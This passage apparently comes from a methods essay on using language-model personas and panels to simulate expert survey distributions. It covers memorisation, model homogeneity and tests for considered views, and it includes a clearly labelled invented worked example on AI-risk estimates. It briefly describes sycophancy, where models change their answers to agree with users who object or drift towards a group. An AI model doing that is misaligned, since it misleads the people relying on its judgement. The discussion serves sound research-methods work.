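Textbooks and news reports repeat the published results of big opinion surveys, so a model that states the right shares may be reproducing them from its training data. Chen and colleagues used only the General Social Survey's rounds from 2016 to 2024 to limit this, but much of that material probably appeared before the models' training ended. They argue that memorisation would improve the overall shares but would not explain the failures with individuals and groups. That argument defends their negative findings but not the positive one, so a divergence of 0.011 may be the best these models could achieve on a question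 nobody had asked before.

Expert surveys raise the same problem. The PhilPapers results are online, and a model that says how many philosophers accept theism may be repeating them. That is fine for someone who only wants the figure, but it isn't evidence that the model could forecast philosophers' answers to a new question. We can't measure how much recall helps by comparing models' results on polls with the weak correlations for annotators. Hardly anyone writes about how five people labelled a particular post, so models probably have little to recall there, but labelling a post also differs from answering a poll in many other ways.

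Some studies of experts have used answers that are unlikely to be in models' training data. Graham and colleagues had access to individual finance chiefs' responses, and Giarimpampa and colleagues collected their own answers from six security professionals. But both studies had models answer as individuals and did not ask them to state a distribution.

A researcher with an unpublished expert survey is well placed to test for recall. The researcher should collect the model's distributions before the results appear, then compare their accuracy with that of two simple forecasts: equal shares for every option, and the average shares from earlier surveys of the same profession. It also helps to include a few published questions and altered versions of them, with a different set of options or a narrower group of experts. A model that does well on the published versions and badly on the altered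 ones is probably relying on recall.

### Different models as respondents

A panel of different models has one clear advantage over repeated runs of a single prompt. Each model is a lasting respondent, so asking it again gives a second answer from the same source. In Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, ten open-weight models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting, moral or masculine a word is, with five repeats each. They treated each rating as a sum:

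rating = overall mean + consensus about the word + the model's bias + the model's idiosyncrasy + noise

Bias is a model's tendency to rate everything high or low, and idiosyncrasy is what is distinctive about its rating of a particular word, apart from that tendency. For a single question, both count as stable differences between models. On average, consensus accounted for 32.1% of the variance and idiosyncrasy for 16.9%, which leaves 51% for bias and noise together. Idiosyncrasy ranged from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34% for whether it seems masculine or feminine.

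The idiosyncrasies were also consistent across scales. A model's unusual ratings on 13 scales explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much of its unusual ratings on the fourteenth as other models' did. So these models differ in lasting ways, but the data can't show whether they differ as people do, because the human ratings were averages. The models' ratings correlated with those averages at 0.48 to 0.67.

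Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, examined what such differences consist of. Seven models from different companies read the question-and-answer part of 1,946 earnings calls, in which managers of large US companies discuss their results with analysts. The models scored each call on 13 measures, including tone, the clarity of the managers' answers and exposure to political risk. On average, 34% of the variance in scores came from the models agreeing that some calls should score higher than others, and 33% came from some models generally giving higher scores than others. The remaining 32% came from how individual models scored particular calls. Each model scored each call only once, so that last part mixes the models' consistent differences over particular calls with random noise.

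In one call, the managers of Best Buy, an electronics retailer, discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model cited the tariffs and scored political risk at 0.75 out of 1. Alibaba's model also mentioned the tariffs but gave a score of 0, because it did not count them as political risk. The gap of 0.75 comes from how the models interpreted the question, so it is not evidence that anyone disagrees about Best Buy. A panel of models is still useful here, because a researcher who reads their reasons can find such ambiguities in a question before any expert sees it.

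### Where models agree too much

Models tend to make the same choices when they choose words or arguments instead of scores. Jiang, Chai and colleagues called this an "artificial hivemind" in a 2025 paper of that name. They used 26,000 open-ended requests and found that individual models repeat themselves and, more strikingly, that different models give similar answers. The size of the effect is in dispute. Schaeffer and colleagues later showed that the study's test would count 20 to 32% of pairs of truly different answers as similar, although some of the effect remained under a stricter analysis.

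In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) counts identical words, which avoids the problem of judging how similar answers are. Parikh gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees named. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. Models that didn't give the most common answer mostly chose the same alternative. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard.

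For 14 categories, Parikh could compare the models' answers, counting one vote per model, with the first answers American students gave around 2004. The top answer received 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the students'. The effective number of answers, meaning how many equally popular answers would be as varied, was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students. The comparison is approximate because the students, unlike the models, listed as many examples as they could. It is still a strong reason not to treat 105 models as 105 respondents, and it is consistent with many related sources being worth only a few independent ones.

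The same thing happens with arguments, which require judgment in a way that naming a tree does not. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 short essays that invited writers had contributed to 195 debates in the *New York Times* with five models' answers to the same questions. The models came from different companies. Of the human writers' main arguments, 65.3% were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene but no longer pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued this, while others wrote about advertising, cultural differences or religious ritual.

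Two features of the comparison widen the gap. Newspaper editors have reason to invite people who will say different things, so the writers were probably more varied than a random group of specialists. Kim and colleagues also used one representative argument per model, which removes the variety between a model's own runs. Neither seems likely to explain a difference between 65% and 3%.

The models produced a wider range of arguments when Kim and colleagues asked for a set of essays that differed as much as possible. Between 45 and 82% of a model's main arguments were then unique. Each model covered about half of the distinct human arguments, and all five together covered 74%, including 98% of those that several people had made but only 68% of those that one person had made. However, 40 to 52% of each model's arguments matched nothing in the human essays. A panel of models can therefore help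 draw up a list of positions for experts to consider, but it can't show which positions experts hold.

These results explain how a panel of models can disagree too little on some questions and too much on others. The models converge on a familiar choice when asked to name something or make a case, but each applies its own standard when asked for a number on a loosely defined scale. A researcher could therefore get consensus or wide disagreement on the same subject by changing the format of the question.

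### Seven models and the financial analysts

The spread among models could still be useful if it were widest where experts also disagree. Boustanifar and Mansouri tested this using earnings calls. For each call, they averaged the disagreement among the seven models over the 13 measures, then checked whether this average predicted how far apart financial analysts' forecasts of the next quarter's earnings would be. Across 1,889 calls, it did not (coefficient = −0.0019, *t* = −1.23). Nor did it predict the size of the analysts' errors, trading volume or price swings.

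The study had enough data to detect any relationship large enough to be useful, so a small sample doesn't explain this null result. Dividing the coefficient by the *t*-statistic gives a standard error of about 0.0015, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.005 to +0.001. The analysts' disagreement has a standard deviation of 0.103 across calls. Even at the top of the interval, one standard deviation more disagreement among the models would come with only about 1% of a standard deviation more among the analysts.

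This result rules out less than it may seem to, because the models and the analysts had different tasks. The models scored the language of a call, while the analysts forecast earnings, and managers can speak clearly about a company whose profits are hard to predict. The regression also held constant how much the analysts had disagreed before the call, so it would have missed a tendency for the models to disagree most about companies on which analysts always disagree. Averaging 13 measures could also have hidden a relationship that holds for only one or two of them.

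The result is therefore good evidence against using differences between models' text scores as a sign of ambiguity that will later divide analysts. It doesn't show whether models would disagree where analysts do if both forecast the same earnings from the same information. Boustanifar and Mansouri mention two studies, *Large Language Model Disagreement* and *The Market's Mirror*, that use differences between models' forecasts or personas' answers to measure how much investors' beliefs differ. A test on another profession should give models and experts the same question and compare the spreads of their answers with and without adjusting for earlier disagreement.

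Another reason for caution is that the spread between models' scores can narrow just because companies release new models. Boustanifar and Mansouri rescored the same sample of 250 calls with September 2026 versions of the OpenAI and Google models. The correlation between the two sets of scores rose from 0.68 to 0.73 for the clarity of managers' answers, and from 0.37 to 0.61 for a measure that requires counting specific details.

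### Choosing between the two

Asking the model to state a distribution is preferable when the aim is to forecast how many experts would choose each option in a survey. It takes only a few calls, and it doesn't rely on getting variety from requests for a typical answer. The forecast is most trustworthy for professions that have already answered similar questions in public, but that is also where it adds least. It doesn't show which views experts tend to hold together, and a model may estimate that 10% of experts hold a view without being able to explain why any of them does.

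Different models are more useful for checking a conclusion than for measuring disagreement. Readers need to know if a second model's risk estimate is twice the first's. The models should come from different developers, because Parikh found that related models share unusual answers. Each model, like each persona, should answer more than once. Agreement among models can't replace agreement among specialists who have done separate work.

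With either method, a small number of answers from real experts is worth collecting. If twenty experts answer five of the fifty questions, their answers can show whether the stated distributions are too flat, or whether the questions that divide the models also divide the profession. The researcher would then know how accurate the method was on similar questions when using it to forecast the other 45.

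## Testing for considered views and reporting the result

If an analyst wants to treat a simulated expert's answer as a position in its own right, for example in a risk assessment, the answer has to behave like a considered view. Someone with a considered view keeps the same position when asked again, can give reasons for it, and gives other answers that are consistent with it. Matching a survey's percentages isn't enough, because a model could forecast them perfectly even if nobody who took the survey had thought about the question.

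Besides a considered view, an answer can come from repeat noise or from a fixed habit, such as always choosing the middle option or giving 10% to any alarming possibility. Asking again exposes noise but not habit, because a habit is as stable as a considered view. Someone who has thought about a question should also be willing to change their answer when they hear a good argument, so an answer that never changes is suspicious too.

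### Five tests

| Test | Considered view | Repeat noise | Fixed habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | Same answer | Answer changes | Same answer |
| Reword the question and reverse the options | Same answer | Changes as much as on re-asking | Follows a position, a phrase or a favourite number |
| Ask for reasons | Specific reasons that the answer depends on | Similar reasons for different answers | Stock reasons that would fit many questions |
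| Give the best counterargument, then mere pushback | Moves or replies to the argument, but ignores the pushback | Moves at random either way | Never moves, or gives in to both |
| Ask related questions | Answers fit together | Answers conflict at random | Same answer even where it should differ |

Each test should start in a new conversation with the same persona. The repeated runs from an ordinary variance analysis are enough for the first test.

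If a model has a considered view, rewording the question should change its answer no more than asking again does. Reversing the options exposes a preference for a position, since a model that always picks the second of five options will switch from "disagree" to "agree". It can't expose a preference for the middle option, which stays in the same place, so the analyst should also try a scale without a midpoint. For a probability, the analyst can ask for the chance that the event will *not* happen. The two answers should add up to 100%, so answering 10% to both shows a preference for that number.

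Models can write plausible reasons for almost any answer, so the analyst has to check whether the answer depends on the reasons given. If a persona puts a risk at 4% because developers will catch dangerous behaviour in testing, the analyst can ask for its estimate assuming that testing fails. If the estimate stays at 4%, it did not depend on that reason. The analyst can also compare runs that gave different numbers, since a persona that makes the same three points for 4% and for 15% has given no grounds for preferring either.

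The counterargument should address the persona's own reason and ideally come from an expert who disagrees. Mere pushback is a reply with no new information, such as "I don't agree. Are you sure?" Suppose a persona's average estimate falls from 30% to 20% after the argument. If mere pushback also lowers it to 20%, the argument made no difference, but if pushback lowers it only to 29%, the argument accounts for nine of the ten points. A bad argument of the same length and tone is a useful extra control, because a model may respond to confident prose regardless of its content.

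Post-trained models often change their answers to agree with users who object, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Personas in a simulated Delphi panel can shift towards the group in a similar way. In Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware study, one Claude persona lowered its ransom estimate towards the group's, while its GPT-5.1 counterpart argued for the same reading of the question, as someone with a considered view would.

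Related questions work best as a test when their answers are logically connected. For example, the chance that AI causes human extinction within 100 years can't be higher than the chance that it ever does. Questions that only share a theme are a weaker test, because people's answers to them often don't fit together neatly either.

All five tests establish only whether a model's answer holds up in the ways a thoughtful expert's would, so an analyst can apply them without settling whether the model believes anything.

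### Experiments with wording and answer format

Researchers have mostly tested the second row of the table. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave models a popular political quiz and found that their answers changed when they could reply in their own words. By contrast, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, used 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and found models relatively consistent across paraphrases, translations, related questions, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions. But the models were less consistent on controversial topics, such as euthanasia, than on uncontroversial ones, such as Thanksgiving, and expert surveys tend to cover controversial topics.

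Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reached a harsher verdict in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions with four-point scales. They reversed the order of the options and varied whether the model had to reply with an option's number or its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of 15 countries. They set the temperature to 0 and ran each query three times, so random sampling is unlikely to be the main cause.

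The two verdicts may be compatible. On a four-point scale, 0.114 is only about a third of the distance between neighbouring options. A model can therefore give similar answers across formats and still be too inconsistent for comparing countries, whose averages are close together. Individual experts are often much further apart. The standard deviation of 1.32 on Field's off-switch question is 0.33 on the same 0 to 1 scale, so a shift of 0.114 would be about a third of that standard deviation. Such a shift would distort a comparison with the experts but not overwhelm it.

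Khan and colleagues also had the models judge 600 pairs of job application letters. GPT-4o had rewritten each letter in two contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, to cover six cultural dimensions. The researchers then changed how they asked for the ratings:

| Change | Dimensions with a significant shift |
|---|---|
| Rate the letters together or separately | 3 of 6 |
| Give reasons before the rating, or no reasons | 3 of 6 |
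| Use a scale of four, five or six points | 5 of 6 |
| Answer as a hiring manager, job applicant or career coach | 3 of 6 |

Asking for reasons can change the answer (second row), so an analyst should record the answer without reasons first. Differences between personas also need to be interpreted with caution (last row). Khan and colleagues chose three roles that they thought should not lead to different views of a letter's quality, yet the ratings often differed. If they differed because a career coach has different priorities from a hiring manager, the model's reasons should mention those priorities.

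An earlier study had made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, and concluded that it valued some nationalities more than others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparisons for 11 countries, in both orders. GPT-4o again ranked the countries when a four-point scale forced a preference, but it chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale that added a neutral option.

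That unanimous neutrality could be a considered view that lives have equal value, or a habit of avoiding the subject. Asking the model for reasons would help to tell which, as would adding a comparison with an easier answer, such as one life against a thousand in the same country. If the model still gave no preference, its neutrality would be a habit.

### Holding people to the same standard

The political scientist Philip Converse raised a similar problem about voters in 1964. Interviewers had asked a panel of Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Answers about whether the government should leave housing and electricity to private companies correlated about as strongly over four years as over two. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the correlation should have weakened over the longer period, for example from 0.3 over two years to about 0.09 over four.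 Converse concluded that a minority held firm opinions and the rest answered as if tossing a coin.

Converse called these answers "non-attitudes". Critics replied that vague questions can make people with real opinions look just as unstable. Either way, checking for the pattern takes at least three rounds. Researchers could do this by repeating some questions to a regular panel, such as the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which answers questions about AI every month.

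AI researchers' answers also depend heavily on wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023 with 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, even though the two dates should be close because an occupation is roughly a collection of tasks.

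Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the 69-year gap. Respondents had considered specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before the occupation question, and only the task question told them to assume no major disruption to science. Even within the task question, the way respondents were asked to answer had a large effect. Those who named the year by which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

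The gap persisted in a newer wave that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The dates were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, still 56 years apart. Nobody could defend both dates as one person's considered view, but they are group forecasts, so they don't show how many individuals would contradict themselves.

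Questions about catastrophe were less sensitive. Grace and colleagues asked different random groups for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment:

| Wording | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause involving AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Any such cause, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

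Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so the second row should not be higher than the first. Its median is twice as high, but chance could explain this, because the shares differ by only four percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.4. People favour round numbers, so a median can double from 5 to 10% if a few answers move across the midpoint.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey gives some idea of how much thought lay behind the answers. Respondents rated how much they had considered the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, starting from "I can't remember thinking about this". Those in the lowest two of five categories gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This is good evidence that worried activists did not drive the result, as AI Impacts argues. It also means that we can't use the median to distinguish researchers who worked out an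 estimate from those who picked a small round number.

Answer format may matter even more for very small risks. AI Impacts cites an experiment in which one group saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". That group gave extinction probabilities nearly six orders of magnitude lower than usual. AI Impacts knows of no other study that has found so large an effect, and doubts that this result undermines the survey.

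There is also some evidence about how people respond to arguments. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked 89 people a version of the extinction question before and after an event at Harvard University. Soares, who heads a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, gave a short talk, and Kestin then raised counterarguments in a longer conversation. Answers rose for 29 people, fell for six and stayed the same for 54. If noise moves people up and down equally often, it would explain about 12 of the 35 changes. The other 23 could reflect the arguments or pressure to agree with the speaker, and the study had no comparison group to help separate the two.

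Of 15 people who knew little about the subject, nine raised their estimates. Of ten self-described experts, none did and two lowered theirs. The experts may have already heard the arguments and taken them into account, or they may have been unwilling to change their minds. Their answers alone can't show which, so people who don't change their estimates need to explain why, just as a model does.

### 241 models and the same extinction question

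Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the first of the three extinction wordings to 241 models from 33 developers. Each model answered five times at every reasoning setting it offered. The comparison with the 2023 survey uses each model's average at its default setting:

| | AI researchers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 10.0% |
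| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0 to 70% | 3.5 to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation | 23.0 points | 4.6 points |

The disagreement ratio is 0.20. Some of the researchers' spread is surely noise, since each answered only once. But even if noise made up half their variance, the stable half would have a standard deviation of about 16 points, more than three times the models'.

The models did moderately well on the first test. The intraclass correlation was 0.54 for single answers and 0.85 for averages of five, so most of the remaining differences between the averages were stable. Models also chose the most likely cause of a catastrophe from four options. In 72% of the combinations of model and setting, the model chose the same cause on all five runs, even though Kauk shuffled the options each time. Overall, 88% of answers named loss of control over AI.

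The model's explanations raise more doubt, because 18% of them refer to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. A model that answers 10% because researchers say so adds no independent evidence. Kauk suggests that the narrow spread plausibly reflects an average of what people have written, shaped by post-training. But training on many writers should preserve their differences, so post-training and the request for a "best estimate" are more likely to have narrowed the spread.

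Kauk used one wording and did not argue with the models, so we can't tell from these results whether an answer of 10% is a considered view or a habit. An easy next step would be to ask the same models about other catastrophes in the same format. If they also gave about 10% to a risk that specialists put far lower, we would learn little about AI from the number.

The models are not a good substitute for the researchers, even though the averages look closer in the newer survey wave, where the median for this question was also 10%. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers in that wave gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. Hardly any of the models' answers fell in either group.

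### One question from start to finish

Nearly everyone in the 2023 survey also answered a broader question. Respondents had to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%.

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a model could have shown how far apart the researchers' answers were. The model and its results below are invented. The analyst writes 20 personas based on real researchers' published work and runs each one 50 times with the survey's exact wording. The 1,000 answers have a mean of 9% and a standard deviation of 5 points.

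| Chance of an extremely bad outcome | Researchers | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 42% | 20% |
| From 5% to just under 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 10% or more | 38% | 40% |

The close match in the bottom row is little evidence of a similar spread, because 10% is close to the model's mean and about 40% of its answers would be above 10% even if they were much less spread out. In the other two rows, the model's share is twice the researchers' just below 10% and less than half of theirs under 5%.

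The total variance in the answers is 25. Variation when the same persona is asked again accounts for 16 of this, and apparently stable differences between personas account for the other 9, so the intraclass correlation is 0.36. The personas' average answers range from 3% to 15%.

The analyst writes a second version of the question and runs each version with the outcomes in both orders. Putting "extremely bad" first raises the mean from 9% to 13%. Of the 9 units of variance that looked stable, 4 come from differences in how the personas' answers shift between versions. The remaining 5 correspond to a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points.

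When asked for their reasons, eleven personas mainly cite surveys of AI researchers, which is circular because they are supposed to stand in for those researchers. Five others give the same reasons whether they answer 4% or 12%. The last four give specific reasons, and their estimates change in the expected direction when the analyst tells them to assume that a reason is false.

Each of these four personas gets a strong counterargument in 50 conversations and pushback without an argument in another 50. Repeated answers vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.8. Two personas move equally far in both cases. The other two move by 4 and 6 points after the counterargument and by less than 1 point after pushback alone.

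*Asking related questions.* The analyst asks the last two personas for the chance of extinction or disempowerment from any AI cause, and separately from loss of control. One answers 6% and 4%, which is coherent. The other answers 5% and 9%, which can't both be right because loss of control is one of the AI causes, and the gap is too large to be noise. So only one of the 20 personas passes every test.

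A persona that fails these tests can still be useful. The three others that gave specific reasons may have raised arguments that the analyst should put to real experts. The 2023 respondents never took these tests, so nobody knows how many would have passed.

### A faulty report and a sound one

An analyst who stopped after the first 1,000 answers might write:

> We consulted 1,000 simulated AI researchers. They put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 9% (95% confidence interval: 8.7 to 9.3%). Opinion was divided, with 40% putting the chance at 10% or more. This matches the 38% in a leading survey of human researchers and validates our method.

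The narrow interval is falsely precise. It is calculated as if the 1,000 calls were 1,000 researchers, when there were 20 personas and one model. Reversing the outcomes moved the mean by 4 points, more than ten times the interval's margin of 0.3.

Reporting that "opinion was divided" would create a false controversy, because almost two thirds of the variance is noise and a persona would often cross the 10% line in the next run. Analysts can also create a false controversy by raising the temperature, or by removing a neutral option so that every persona has to take a side.

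False consensus is the opposite error, and comes from samples that are too narrow. If the analyst had run the model once per persona at a low temperature and got 20 answers between 8 and 10%, they might have reported that experts broadly agree. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus on AI risk that doesn't exist among people. In Kauk's data, answers from models released on or after March 5, 2026 had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, down from 5.5 for earlier models, perhaps because newer models are trained in similar ways.

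Reports on human surveys can make this mistake too. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines about the 2023 survey reporting that researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The 5% was the median of individual answers that ranged from 0 to 100%.

A sound report on the invented case could read:

We gave one model 20 personas based on published work, and its answers did not reproduce the disagreement among AI researchers in a 2023 survey. Only 20% of its answers were below 5%, compared with 42% of the researchers'. Its mean answer was 9% when the outcomes were in the survey's order and 13% when the order was reversed. Differences between personas that held across versions had a standard deviation of about 2 points, compared with 4 points for repeated answers from one persona. One persona passed all five of our tests for a considered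 view. Eleven personas relied mainly on expert surveys, so we do not treat the mean as independent evidence about the risk. The survey asked each researcher only once, and some will have changed their minds since 2023.

This version is less exciting, but it shows readers what the model is good for and gives the failed comparison as much space as the one that seemed to work.

### What to claim and what to disclose

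The wording of a conclusion should depend on where the spread came from:

| Source of the spread | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one prompt | The model answers yes on 60 of 100 runs | 60% of experts would answer yes |
| Different wordings | Reversing the options moves the mean by 4 points | Opinions differ by 4 points |
| Personas, with noise removed | These descriptions change the model's answers by about 2 points | Specialists differ by about 2 points |
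| Personas, checked against experts on similar questions | The method came close to this panel's spread on those questions | The method will work for another profession |
| Different models | These models give different answers | The field is divided |
| Stated distribution | The model forecasts that 30% of the group would agree | 30% of the group agree |
| One answer from each expert | These experts' answers differed on this wording | Their views differ lastingly |
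| Repeated answers from each expert | The differences persist on re-asking | Each expert has a considered view |

Readers can check such claims only if the report includes enough detail:

- what the spread is meant to measure, and whether the analyst decided this before seeing the results
- the exact models, the dates of the runs, and the temperature and reasoning settings
- every prompt in full, with the source of each persona and any briefing or earlier answers it contained
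- the numbers of personas, wordings and repeats as separate figures, with the number of refusals and unusable replies
- the spread divided into its parts, with intervals, next to the spread of runs without a persona
- the results of each test for considered views, including those that most personas failed
- who the experts were, how the organisers recruited them, how many replied, when they answered and whether anyone asked them twice
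- whether the model could have seen the survey's results in training, and how often its reasons mentioned them

Researchers should publish their prompts and raw answers where possible. Kauk released both, so anyone who suspects that 10% is just a default answer can start by reading the models' explanations.
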